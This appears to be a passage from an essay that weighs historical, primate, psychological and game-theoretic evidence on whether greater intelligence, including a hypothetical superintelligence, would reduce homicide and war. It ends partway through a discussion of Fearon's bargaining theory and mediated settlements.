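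A rough calculation suggests that this could do little. Suppose the highest figure, 2 per cent, consisted of exactly the most aggressive men, and all of them died childless. If aggressiveness follows a bell curve, the average among the remaining men would be about 0.05 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) lower. The mothers do not change, which halves the effect on the children. If about half of the variation is hereditary, the effect halves again, to little more than 0.01 standard deviations per generation. If killers are the men beyond some fixed point on the curve, a tenfold fall in killing requires the average to drop by about 0.8 standard deviations, which would take more than sixty generations, or over 1,500 years.

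The rates also rose again after the mid-twentieth century, roughly doubling in Scandinavia within a generation, which is too fast for evolution to explain. The age and sex of violent offenders have hardly changed since the Middle Ages.

Laws and customs about killing over an insult have changed. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher to death for calling his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honorable manslaughter", and Oechen paid the dead man's family and lived respectably afterward. Over the next two centuries, judges and princes across Europe took such cases away from the families and began to punish the killer as a criminal. Gradually, men were no longer obliged to fight when insulted.

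Historians disagree about which change mattered most. Many start from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that people learned self-control as rulers took over the use of force and as trade made them depend on one another. Eisner accepts much of this but doubts that state force caused the decline in killing. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants and remained violent, while killing declined in the Low Countries without a strong central state. He thinks trust in the state explains more than fear of it. The historian Randolph Roth found that homicide in New England fell as white Protestant colonists grew more united against Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king, rather than after courts or policing improved. That kind of solidarity would be a poor model for the whole world because it depended on shared enemies.

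Protestant discipline, literacy and schooling may also have contributed to the decline, and they would have changed how people thought without changing their brains. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes part of the decline to improved reasoning. If he is right, the decline offers some support to the sufficiency claim. It still counts against the necessity claim, because people made the improvement with the minds they already had.

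The decline took place under governments that had authority over the people in dispute. No government has that authority over states, and the same rulers who disarmed their subjects also built Europe's professional armies. This is a reason to doubt that violence between states will decline in the same way.

### Violence in other mammals

Comparing humans with other animals might show whether our biology dooms us to violence. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations. Across the mammals, members of the same species caused about 0.3 per cent of deaths, including the killing of infants. The researchers predicted a figure of about 2 per cent for humans, based on our position in the mammalian family tree. We descend from a fairly violent line of primates, and we are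 social and territorial, as the more violent mammals tend to be.

Prehistoric bands and tribes came close to the prediction, while chiefdoms were more violent and societies with a state were less so. The estimates vary widely within each period, and many fatal wounds leave no mark on a skeleton, so the match with prehistory may be partly chance. But the human rate has clearly moved both above and below the level ancestry would suggest. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which are each other's closest relatives, also differ sharply in how violent they are. Inheritance seems to give a species a tendency that circumstances can strengthen or weaken.

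In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham draws a distinction that matters more for war, between reactive aggression, such as lashing out at an insult, and proactive aggression, which is planned. Like bonobos, humans are much less reactive than chimpanzees, but we are about as inclined to planned attacks as chimpanzees are. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the wiring between the brain regions differs for the two kinds, so natural selection can reduce one without changing the other. Breeders have produced rats with high proactive and low reactive aggression.

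Wrangham argues in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that early human groups probably had a dominant male who won his place by fighting. He thinks weaker males learned to conspire to kill such bullies, and that over some 300,000 years this removed the worst tempers from the population. On this account, planning together made people calmer in everyday life but also good at organised killing. The theory is hard to test, but if it is even roughly right, everyday good temper and the fall in tavern stabbings are poor evidence about whether states will go to war.

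### Has war declined?

Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined along with homicide. By his figures, annual battle deaths per 100,000 people fell from almost 300 during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. No two great powers have fought each other directly on a large scale since Korea. Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace". The sociologist Michael Mann objects that the name fits only western Europe and North America, and that the United States has fought many wars elsewhere.

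The most serious objection is statistical. Human heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else's father. Deaths in war have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that a few cases are enormously larger than the rest. Suppose that a new war between states begins every two years, that the smallest kills 1,000 people, and that wars at least ten times as deadly are about a third as common. (To be exact, the share falls by a factor of √10.)

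| Deaths in the war | Share of wars this large | Average wait | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 10% | 20 years | 1.5% |
| 1 million or more | 3% | 63 years | 28% |
| 10 million or more | 1% | 200 years | 67% |
| 100 million or more | 0.3% | 630 years | 88% |

In this imaginary world the risk of war never falls, yet two out of three eighty-year periods pass without a war that kills ten million people. Halving the risk of such a war at the start of the period would raise the chance of avoiding one for eighty years from 67 to 82 per cent. Eighty years without such a war is therefore very weak evidence that the risk has fallen. The total number of deaths also depends heavily on the largest war. In a typical hundred wars from this example, the worst kills about ten million people and the other ninety-nine together kill about six million.

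The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb objected to Pinker that very large conflicts come so far apart that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020). The survey also quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who was pleased to report in the 1850s, about sixty years before the First World War, that "wars have been becoming less frequent" and that Britain had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace.

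In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether patterns found decades earlier by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson still held, and what they implied about the long peace since World War II. In related work, he calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it from chance. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), examined separately how often states start conflicts and how far those conflicts escalate. States started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he found no steady decline over two centuries and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began.

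Other researchers do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that place a break in the pattern of wars around 1950, with 1965 as another possibility for wars between states. Other candidates are the 1830s, 1910 and 1994, and each date is less convincing because there are so many. Clauset warns that researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which conflicts they include and what they measure.

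The critics have shown that the long peace does not prove a decline in the risk of war, but they have not ruled one out. In the example above, the risk could have halved without the record showing it. Counts of wars also leave out a reason to expect a decline, which is that nuclear weapons gave the great powers a new motive to avoid fighting each other. Those weapons also raised the number of people a single war could kill.

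According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the most widely used count of armed conflicts, states took part in 65 conflicts in 2025, more than in any other year since the series began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, meaning conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including about 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan.

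*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a paper for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), draws on the same data but gives a total of more than 255,000. PRIO's news item gives 245,000, up from 188,000 in 2024.

The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, or about 62 per cent of all battle deaths. Uppsala's percentage implies about 153,000 battle deaths worldwide, or roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people. That is at least double Pinker's figure for the early years of the century but far below the figure for the Korean War. Even with this war, organised violence and ordinary homicides, which the United Nations puts at more than 400,000 a year, together caused about 1 per cent of all deaths in 2025, about half the share that Gómez and colleagues predicted from our ancestry.

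### Two nuclear near misses

The best evidence on nuclear war may come from the occasions when it nearly began. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and heat and foul air had exhausted them. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought that war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Accounts differ, and historians still argue about how close the captain came to firing.

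The tired captain of B-59 misjudged the situation and Arkhipov corrected him, which is some credit to human judgement. But Arkhipov could have been on any of the four submarines the Soviet navy had sent, so his presence on B-59 was luck. The captain's main problem was a lack of information. The Americans had told Moscow how they would signal to submarines, but the message apparently never reached B-59. A far more intelligent captain who heard the same explosions and knew as little might have come to the same conclusion.

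On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, that the system was untested, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. He reported a false alarm and was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

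Petrov's judgement was excellent, and supporters of enhancement want more judgement like it. But he was also lucky. He had trained as an engineer and knew the system's faults, while his colleagues, he later said, were soldiers who had learned to follow instructions. The false alarm also happened to show only a few missiles. In November 1979, an American training exercise had put a simulated attack by a great many missiles on live warning screens. If the Soviet satellites had falsely reported that many, Petrov's best argument, that a real attack would be large, would have suggested the alarm was real.

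A pessimist could say of these near misses that the outcome each evening seemed to depend on one man's presence. An optimist could reply that the safeguards worked, and that Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe a warning and decide to act on it. The cases can't settle the disagreement, because historians have only been able to study crises that people survived. Studying only wars creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out disputes that were settled peacefully.

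Ordinary people settle most of their quarrels without killing, including most quarrels over land, and they have cut the homicide rate many times over without any enhancement. This record refutes the claim that superhuman intelligence is necessary to reduce violence in ordinary disputes, but it neither supports nor refutes that claim for rare catastrophes. Keeping nearly three-quarters of territorial claims free of deaths is a respectable result for frontier disputes, but the same success rate with one nuclear crisis every twenty years would give only a one in five chance of getting through a century without nuclear war.

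## Are more intelligent people, groups and leaders less violent?

The sufficiency claim implies that raising intelligence would reduce violence. One rough test is whether people with higher measured intelligence are less violent. On average they are, or at least courts convict them of fewer violent crimes. It is less clear why, or whether the same is true of the few people who decide whether to go to war.

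### Conscripts and their brothers

For decades Sweden called up nearly all its young men and gave them an intelligence test at about eighteen. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born from 1961 to 1975 with court records up to 2009. They counted homicide, assault, robbery, threats and similar offences as violent, but not sexual crimes. In families with full brothers, about one man in fifteen had been convicted of a violent crime. The convicted men scored about 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly eleven IQ points, lower than the rest.

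A violent or neglectful home could produce this pattern by itself if it lowered a boy's score and taught him to be violent. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size barely changed the result, but those are crude measures of a boy's upbringing. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. The coefficient in the table is the change in the tendency to violent crime with each extra point on the army's nine-point scale, so a more negative number means a stronger link.

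| Men compared | Coefficient | Coefficient to expect from test error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Men from different families | −0.19 | – |
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Full brothers who grew up together | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |

The last column is there because brothers tend to have similar ability, so more of the difference between their scores is luck on the day. That luck weakens the link even if upbringing has no effect. Test error can account for the result among half-brothers who grew up apart, but not for the much weaker link among full brothers. After allowing for this error, whatever full brothers share seems to explain roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the link.

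If a man of average ability has a 6 per cent chance of a violent conviction, a coefficient of −0.19 implies a chance of about 2.6 per cent for a man 15 IQ points above him. The full brothers' coefficient of −0.10 implies a chance of about 4 per cent.

Comparing siblings can eliminate a link, so it is informative that the link between intelligence and violence survived this test. The Finnish study *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* found that each extra $15,000 of family income was associated with a 23 per cent lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. This difference disappeared between siblings whose parents had earned different amounts when each child was the same age.

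Still, brothers differ in other ways that might explain both the score and the crime. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and impulsiveness is about as heritable as intelligence. Other Swedish conscript records also suggest that genes play a part. Sons of fathers with a violent conviction scored about half a standard deviation lower than other sons. Between cousins, this gap was smaller the more closely related their fathers were, from half-brothers to identical twins, whose sons showed no gap. If some of the same genes affect both intelligence and antisocial behaviour, raising intelligence by another method might reduce crime less than the coefficients suggest. Frisell and colleagues also suspect that less able offenders are easier to catch and do worse under interrogation.

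### What schooling does

Governments can change how long children stay in school, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect. Lochner and Moretti (2002), in *The Effect of Education on Crime*, studied changes in American school-leaving laws, which kept some boys in school longer regardless of their character. An extra year of school lowered the chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.4 for black men.

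In the arrest records Lochner and Moretti studied, one more year of average schooling was associated with almost 30 per cent fewer arrests for murder and assault, 20 per cent fewer for car theft and about 6 per cent fewer for burglary. Arrests for robbery hardly changed. Arrests for rape rose, which Lochner and Moretti found surprising and could not explain.

People who finish school also earn more and have more to lose from a prison sentence, so this is not proof that training the mind makes people peaceful. Lochner and Moretti calculated that higher wages alone could account for much of the effect. Accounting for school leavers' test scores made little difference to their estimates, so the benefit of schooling was mostly separate from the ability those tests measure.

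In *Why does education reduce crime?*, Bell, Costa and Machin (2022) studied later American reforms, from 1980 to 2010, and found that crime fell again, but that better education was not the main reason. According to IZA, a labour economics institute, the reforms had at best very modest effects on attainment and wages. They seem to have worked by keeping teenagers out of trouble at the age when criminal careers begin, which supervision without teaching might have done nearly as well.

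### When clever players cooperate

A war takes at least two sides, so how abler people deal with each other matters more here than how many of them start fights. The repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests when foresight should help. In the repeated arms treaty, a state gets 5 if it alone breaks the limit, 3 if both states keep it and 1 if both break it. A state does at least as well by keeping the limit if *p*, the chance of another round, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

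Impatient leaders need a higher chance of another round, *p*, to keep the treaty. If a leader cares only half as much about each round as about the one before it, the effect is the same as halving *p*, and that leader will break the treaty even when the chance of another round is 90 per cent. A more patient leader would keep it. But if the players will never meet again, *p* is zero, and no amount of patience or foresight gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

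*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested whether intelligence helps people cooperate. Students at the University of Warwick took a reasoning test, and the researchers sorted them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups without telling them. Two days after the test, each student spent 45 minutes playing repeated games for money with a series of partners from the same group. When the researchers asked about a hundred students afterwards, only one or two had guessed how they had been grouped. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

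In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. The two groups started out cooperating at about the same rate, but cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring group.

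The low scorers mostly struggled to cooperate consistently. They were more likely to defect right after both players had cooperated, which earned them two extra points but ended a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this with "goal neglect", a lapse in which people can recite a rule but fail to apply it. The high scorers were, if anything, slightly more likely to answer defection with defection.

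Intelligence made a similar difference in a second game, where players had to stick to a fair compromise although each could gain four points by taking more. It made no lasting difference in two games without such a temptation. One was the stag hunt, in which both players do best by hunting a stag together and neither gains by deserting. The other was the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, so the fair solution is to take turns. High scorers began taking turns slightly sooner, but both groups continued once they had started.

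Niceness does not fully explain why the clever players cooperated, because when the chance of another round dropped to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one odd session. With these payoffs, the formula gives a threshold of only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, but it assumes that the partner will cooperate too. Suppose a player thinks the partner will either always defect or cooperate until somebody defects. If the chance of another round is 75 per cent, cooperating is the better bet as long as there is at least a 16 per cent chance of having a cooperative partner. If the chance of another round is 50 per cent, the player needs to be about 38 per cent sure, and higher intelligence did not reliably produce that much trust.

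This is probably the best evidence for the sufficiency claim above the level of the individual, because the experimenters controlled who played whom. But the experiment differs from war, because the prize for cheating was only two points and the victim could always punish it in a later round. A state that destroys its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack may not face retaliation.

### Leaders' words and leaders' wars

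Few heads of government have sat an intelligence test, so researchers analyse what they say instead. One measure, integrative complexity, scores how far a text recognises several sides of a question and connects them. A speech that divides the world into friends and enemies gets a low score. *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored diplomatic messages from five crises. Complexity was lower in the two crises that led to war (1914 and 1950) than in the three that ended peacefully (1911, 1948 and 1962). It fell as the 1914 crisis reached its climax and rose during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

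Five crises is a small sample. Even if the two that led to war had the two lowest scores, that would happen by chance one time in ten. But Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, found a similar drop in United Nations speeches about the Middle East in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, so the pattern is probably real.

*Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) suggests that a fall in an opponent's integrative complexity may warn of an imminent attack. The decision to attack may come before the fall, since a government that has decided to invade no longer needs to weigh both sides in public. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* discusses stress, ideology and official role as possible influences on the score. The same person's score can also change within months,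 so it is a poor measure of a leader's intelligence.

Morrison's 2024 doctoral thesis, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, used a much larger body of texts by American, British and Russian leaders from the nineteenth century onwards. Morrison also tested an opposing theory, that simple and stubborn leaders might keep the peace by frightening off aggressors. Lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which counts against that theory. Morrison found no statistically significant link between complexity and whether a leader started the violence. The texts were scored automatically, and Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, had found automatic scoring so much less accurate than human scoring that he recommended using human scorers to predict how a crisis would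 end. The software may have improved since.

Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, estimated IQs for all 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush and found that those with higher estimates tended to get better ratings from historians. Only eight presidents, the last of them Ulysses Grant, had an original estimate, which came from a 1926 book that judged their childhood achievements. Simonton filled in the rest statistically, from ratings of the presidents' "intellectual brilliance" and their openness to new experience.

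In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker used these figures to compare presidents' IQs with deaths in war. Between 1946 and 2008, fewer people tended to die in battle in wars involving the United States when the president had a higher IQ (a correlation of −0.45). Pinker calculates that each additional IQ point went with 13,440 fewer deaths, but adds that it is more accurate to say that the three smartest presidents of the period, Kennedy, Carter and Clinton, kept the country out of destructive wars.

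The correlation covers only eleven presidents, and one at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in six. All eleven IQs are statistical estimates. Carter's is high because biographers thought him open to experience, but his score for intellectual brilliance was exactly average for a president and lower than Nixon's or Truman's. Kennedy raised the number of American military advisers in Vietnam from under a thousand to about sixteen thousand, though most of the war's deaths came under his successors.

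The historians' ratings of presidents are no better as a measure of peacefulness. Simonton's *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (2018) lists the number of years a president spent as a wartime commander among the predictors of a high rating. Ratings of character and integrity did not correlate closely with ratings of greatness. A president who quietly settled a dispute that might have become a war would gain little on this scale.

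Where leaders studied may matter too. Barceló (2020), in *Are Western Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?*, found that leaders educated in Western countries started fewer armed disputes, even after controlling for their countries and backgrounds. He theorizes that young people absorb the attitudes of the place where they study, an explanation that has little to do with ability. People who choose to study in the West may also differ beforehand from those who stay at home. Military experience seems to matter as well. Among more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004, those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start disputes.

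The political scientist Clayton Thyne found in 2006 that civil wars were less likely to begin in countries where more children went to school. Schools may well teach people to settle disputes by argument, but the link could also have other causes. A government that can staff a school in every village can usually also pay its police and collect its taxes, and a country sliding into war tends to close its schools. Comparisons between countries can adjust for some of this, but probably not enough to isolate the effect of schooling.

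### Educated killers

The most famous test scores in this debate come from the Nuremberg trial, where the American prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 leading Nazi defendants an adapted German version of a standard IQ test. They averaged 128. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted, scored highest, at 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Only Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper, came near the population average, with 106.

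The officers who led the Einsatzgruppen, the Nazi units that shot Jews in the occupied Soviet Union, were unusually well educated. The units murdered more than a million people. Nine of the seventeen leaders of Einsatzgruppe A held doctorates. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded Einsatzgruppe C when it massacred more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar.

These cases do not show that intelligence made these men murderers. Ministries and security services recruit from universities in any regime, so the people who organise a state's crimes will usually be cleverer than average, as its other administrators are. A historian would have to compare these men with equally able Germans who had the same chance and refused to find out whether ability made any difference. The cases do show that high intelligence and a long education are no safeguard against taking part, and that a large crime needs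 competent administrators. The Swedish statistics would miss nearly all of this kind of violence because they count convictions for assault and robbery.

Terrorism is similar. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková studied 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, who died between 1982 and 1994. About 47 per cent had at least some secondary education, compared with 38 per cent of Lebanese of similar age. The fighters were also slightly less likely to come from poor families. In 2001 surveys, educated Palestinians did not appear less likely to support armed attacks on Israelis. Krueger and Malečková see terrorism as closer to politics than to property crime, and educated people are more active in politics.

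Violent organisations may also prefer able recruits. Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi found that Palestinian groups assigned older and better-educated suicide bombers to more important targets, and that these bombers killed more people and failed less often. So even if more able people were less willing to attack, those who did attack could do more harm.

### Did people reason their way to peace?

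Pinker's larger argument is about whole populations. The political scientist James Flynn showed that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, so an average person today would score around 130 by the standards of a hundred years ago. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, such as saying what two things have in common or finding the rule behind a pattern, and little on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge.

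Pinker thinks this kind of reasoning matters for morality. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Soviet Central Asia that all bears in the snowy far north were white, then asked what colour they were on Novaya Zemlya, an archipelago there. One villager answered that he had only ever seen black bears and did not talk about things he had not seen. A person who will not reason from an imagined premise may also find it hard to ask how a law would look to someone born into another race or nation. Pinker argues that people who get used to such questions find it harder to claim that their own side's interests are special just because it is their side. He calls the result a moral Flynn effect and supports it with some of the evidence above, that more intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes and cooperate more in games.

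The timing fits poorly with Pinker's idea that better reasoning has reduced violence. Most of the long fall in homicide happened before intelligence tests existed, and in many Western countries homicide became more common from the 1960s to the 1980s while scores were still rising. Norwegian conscripts born after the mid-1970s have scored lower than those born earlier, yet Norway has stayed peaceful. Pinker replies that reason is one influence among several. He attributes the earlier declines mainly to stronger states and trade, and the later rise in crime to a change in manners that weakened self-control. He expects abstract reasoning to have mattered most after 1945, in the decline of war between rich countries and in campaigns against racism and cruelty. This is plausible but very hard to test, because other causes could outweigh reasoning in any particular decade.

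Others doubt that people became more intelligent. By today's standards the average person of 1910 would score about 70 on an IQ test, yet such people ran farms and factories well. Flynn himself thought that modern life had taught people to classify things and take hypothetical cases seriously, rather than giving them better brains. Pinker can accept this, since his theory depends on abstract habits of thought. But if the gain came from schools and office work, it is better evidence that teaching reduces violence than that superhuman intelligence would.

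Clever people have also talked their countries into wars. The usual example is the brilliant advisers who took the United States into Vietnam under Kennedy and Johnson. Pinker replies that less intelligent advisers would probably not have kept the country out, and that Nixon kept fighting ferociously after the brilliant advisers had left. He treats Nazism as a revolt against reason, an ideology that open argument would have demolished. The Nazis did silence their critics before those critics could win any arguments. But men with doctorates accepted the ideology, and if their thinking doesn't count as reason, rising test scores are weak evidence that there is more reason in the world.

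Simonton's 2018 paper appeared in a collection about why the world still had such severe problems if IQs had risen by more than thirty points in a century. He suggested, among other things, that the problems had grown faster than the scores. That is the second premise of the argument for the necessity claim, and it fits the history of weapons between 1910 and 1960 rather well. Scores rose by perhaps fifteen points in that period, while the largest bomb went from a few kilograms of explosive to the equivalent of millions of tons.

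### Beyond the human range

These findings are hard to extend to a mind far more capable than any person. The Swedish army's scale put everyone in the top 4 per cent into a single category, so it can't distinguish a man with an IQ of 130 from one with an IQ of 160. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, which covers all Finnish males born in 1987, reports that offending falls with intelligence in a mostly straight line, with signs of a bend at the very lowest and very highest scores. Any extrapolation to superhuman intelligence would have to start from those highest scores, where the trend may change.

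Extrapolating the link between intelligence and violent convictions to an imaginary man with an IQ of 200 gives estimates that differ by a factor of ninety between two reasonable readings of the same data. If a man of average ability has a 6 per cent chance of a violent conviction, the coefficient for men from different families gives this man a chance of about one in 46,000, while the coefficient for full brothers gives about one in 500. Neither estimate covers the chance that he would start a war.

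The correlations also come from people who, whatever their intelligence, dislike pain, grew up among other people and need their neighbours' help. More intelligent people may be less violent partly because they have better jobs to lose. That effect would shrink if everybody became more intelligent together, and it would not apply to a machine with no job and no fear of prison. The evidence on modest gains in ordinary people is mildly encouraging. There is no sign that a few extra IQ points make people more violent in general, and some sign that they make people steadier partners.

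Pinker's explanation of why reason leads to peace requires that reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and argue with them. Humans meet both conditions almost automatically. A superintelligence might want something other than its own well-being, and if it were powerful enough, people could do nothing to affect that well-being.

Experiments with players of unequal intelligence give a faint idea of how such a relationship might go. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that mixing high and low scorers on an intelligence test raised cooperation overall. Low scorers earned more than they did among themselves and high scorers earned less, which gave high scorers a reason to prefer playing with each other. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and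 Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because high scorers trusted a partner less when they knew the partner was less able. In a version of the battle of the sexes, high scorers tried to force the outcome they liked best.

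## Would perfectly rational opponents still go to war?

Even if abler people cooperate better in experiments, critics of the sufficiency claim think that hostile governments would sometimes fight without making any mistake. The strongest argument for this comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why governments don't settle their disputes before fighting. War harms both sides, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting finally produces.

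In *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) call an act rational if it best serves the agent's aims, given what the agent believes, even if the aims are cruel and the beliefs are false. This is close to Bostrom's sense of "intelligence", so better reasoning alone would not have prevented a war between rational states.

Older theories explained war mainly by motives and did not easily explain why most pairs of states with real conflicts of interest never fought. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that scholars now understand war as a failure of bargaining.

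### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both claim an oilfield worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and both know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. War would cost A 10 and B 15. On average, A would get 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B would get 40 − 15 = 25. Any split that gives A between 50 and 75 is therefore better for both than war. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width, 25, is the sum of the two costs.

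In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and the costs of war, as fractions of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Such a range exists for every value of *p*, so unequal strength does not by itself explain a war. Nor does greed, since both states may want the whole oilfield and still prefer a share of it to a fight. Fearon makes the same point about the lack of a world government. Nothing stops A from attacking, but A would get less from attacking than from a deal.

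The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries and that the prize can be divided, at least with the help of side payments. The range of acceptable splits narrows as the losses from war shrink. If better weapons cut those losses to 1 on each side, only splits between 59 and 61 would satisfy both, so an invention that made war less destructive could make it harder to avoid.

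### Secrets and bluffs

Now suppose A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 50 per cent. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and will not accept less. B expects 50 − 15 = 35, so it will offer A at most 65. No split satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 30 points and the total cost of war is only 25.

Fearon relies on an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that rational people with the same information should reach the same probability. By this argument, if A and B disagree about A's chances, each must have private information about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot check. In principle they could share this information, agree on A's chances and find the bargaining range again.

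But each side has a reason to lie. If B could get better terms by claiming that it was strong or did not mind a war, it would do so even if the claim were false. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved a version of this for a simple model in which A makes one demand and B either accepts it or fights. Letting B send a message first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. If both sides were more intelligent, B might lie more skilfully, but A would also be more suspicious.

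Actions can be more convincing than speeches if a weaker or less determined state would be afraid to copy them. Mobilising an army, for example, is convincing largely because it might start a war. A rational government may therefore run a real risk of war to be believed.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 shows how a secret can block a deal. The two empires were rivals in Korea and Manchuria, and during 1903 Japan repeatedly offered to compromise. The Tsar's government conceded little because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Most European observers also expected Russia to win easily. But Japan's chief of staff put its chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once.

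In Fearon's account, the Japanese knew more than the Russians. Their intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and they understood how much a decade of reform had improved their own largely untested army. If they could have convinced the Russians of this, they might have got the compromise they wanted. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Japanese secrecy caused only part of the Russian error, though. Many Russians despised the Japanese army, and better judgement might have corrected that.

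War can also break out when both sides agree about their strength. Suppose they again agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but A cannot tell whether B's losses in a war would be 15 or only 5. B would concede up to 75 if its losses would be 15, and up to 65 if they would be 5. A can safely demand 65, or it can demand 75 and get a war, worth 50 to it, if B's losses would be only 5. The larger demand gives A more on average whenever A thinks the higher figure is more than 60 per cent likely. A might therefore knowingly accept a risk of war of nearly 40 per cent.

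### Could a better procedure get round the secrets?

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a theorem about the limits of bargaining. A seller owns an object that a buyer might want, and each knows only what it is worth to himself. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within ranges that overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both. Both people care only about their average gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the object is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

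For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The best possible procedure produces a sale only when the object is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales, those with the smallest gains, never happen. This loss depends on the conditions. If the object can be worth only 1 or 4 to the seller and only 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale.

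Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* that if the only secret is how much each side would suffer in a war, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, which in the example means 60 for A and 40 for B. Both sides accept because each does better with this split than by fighting, however much it would suffer in a war.

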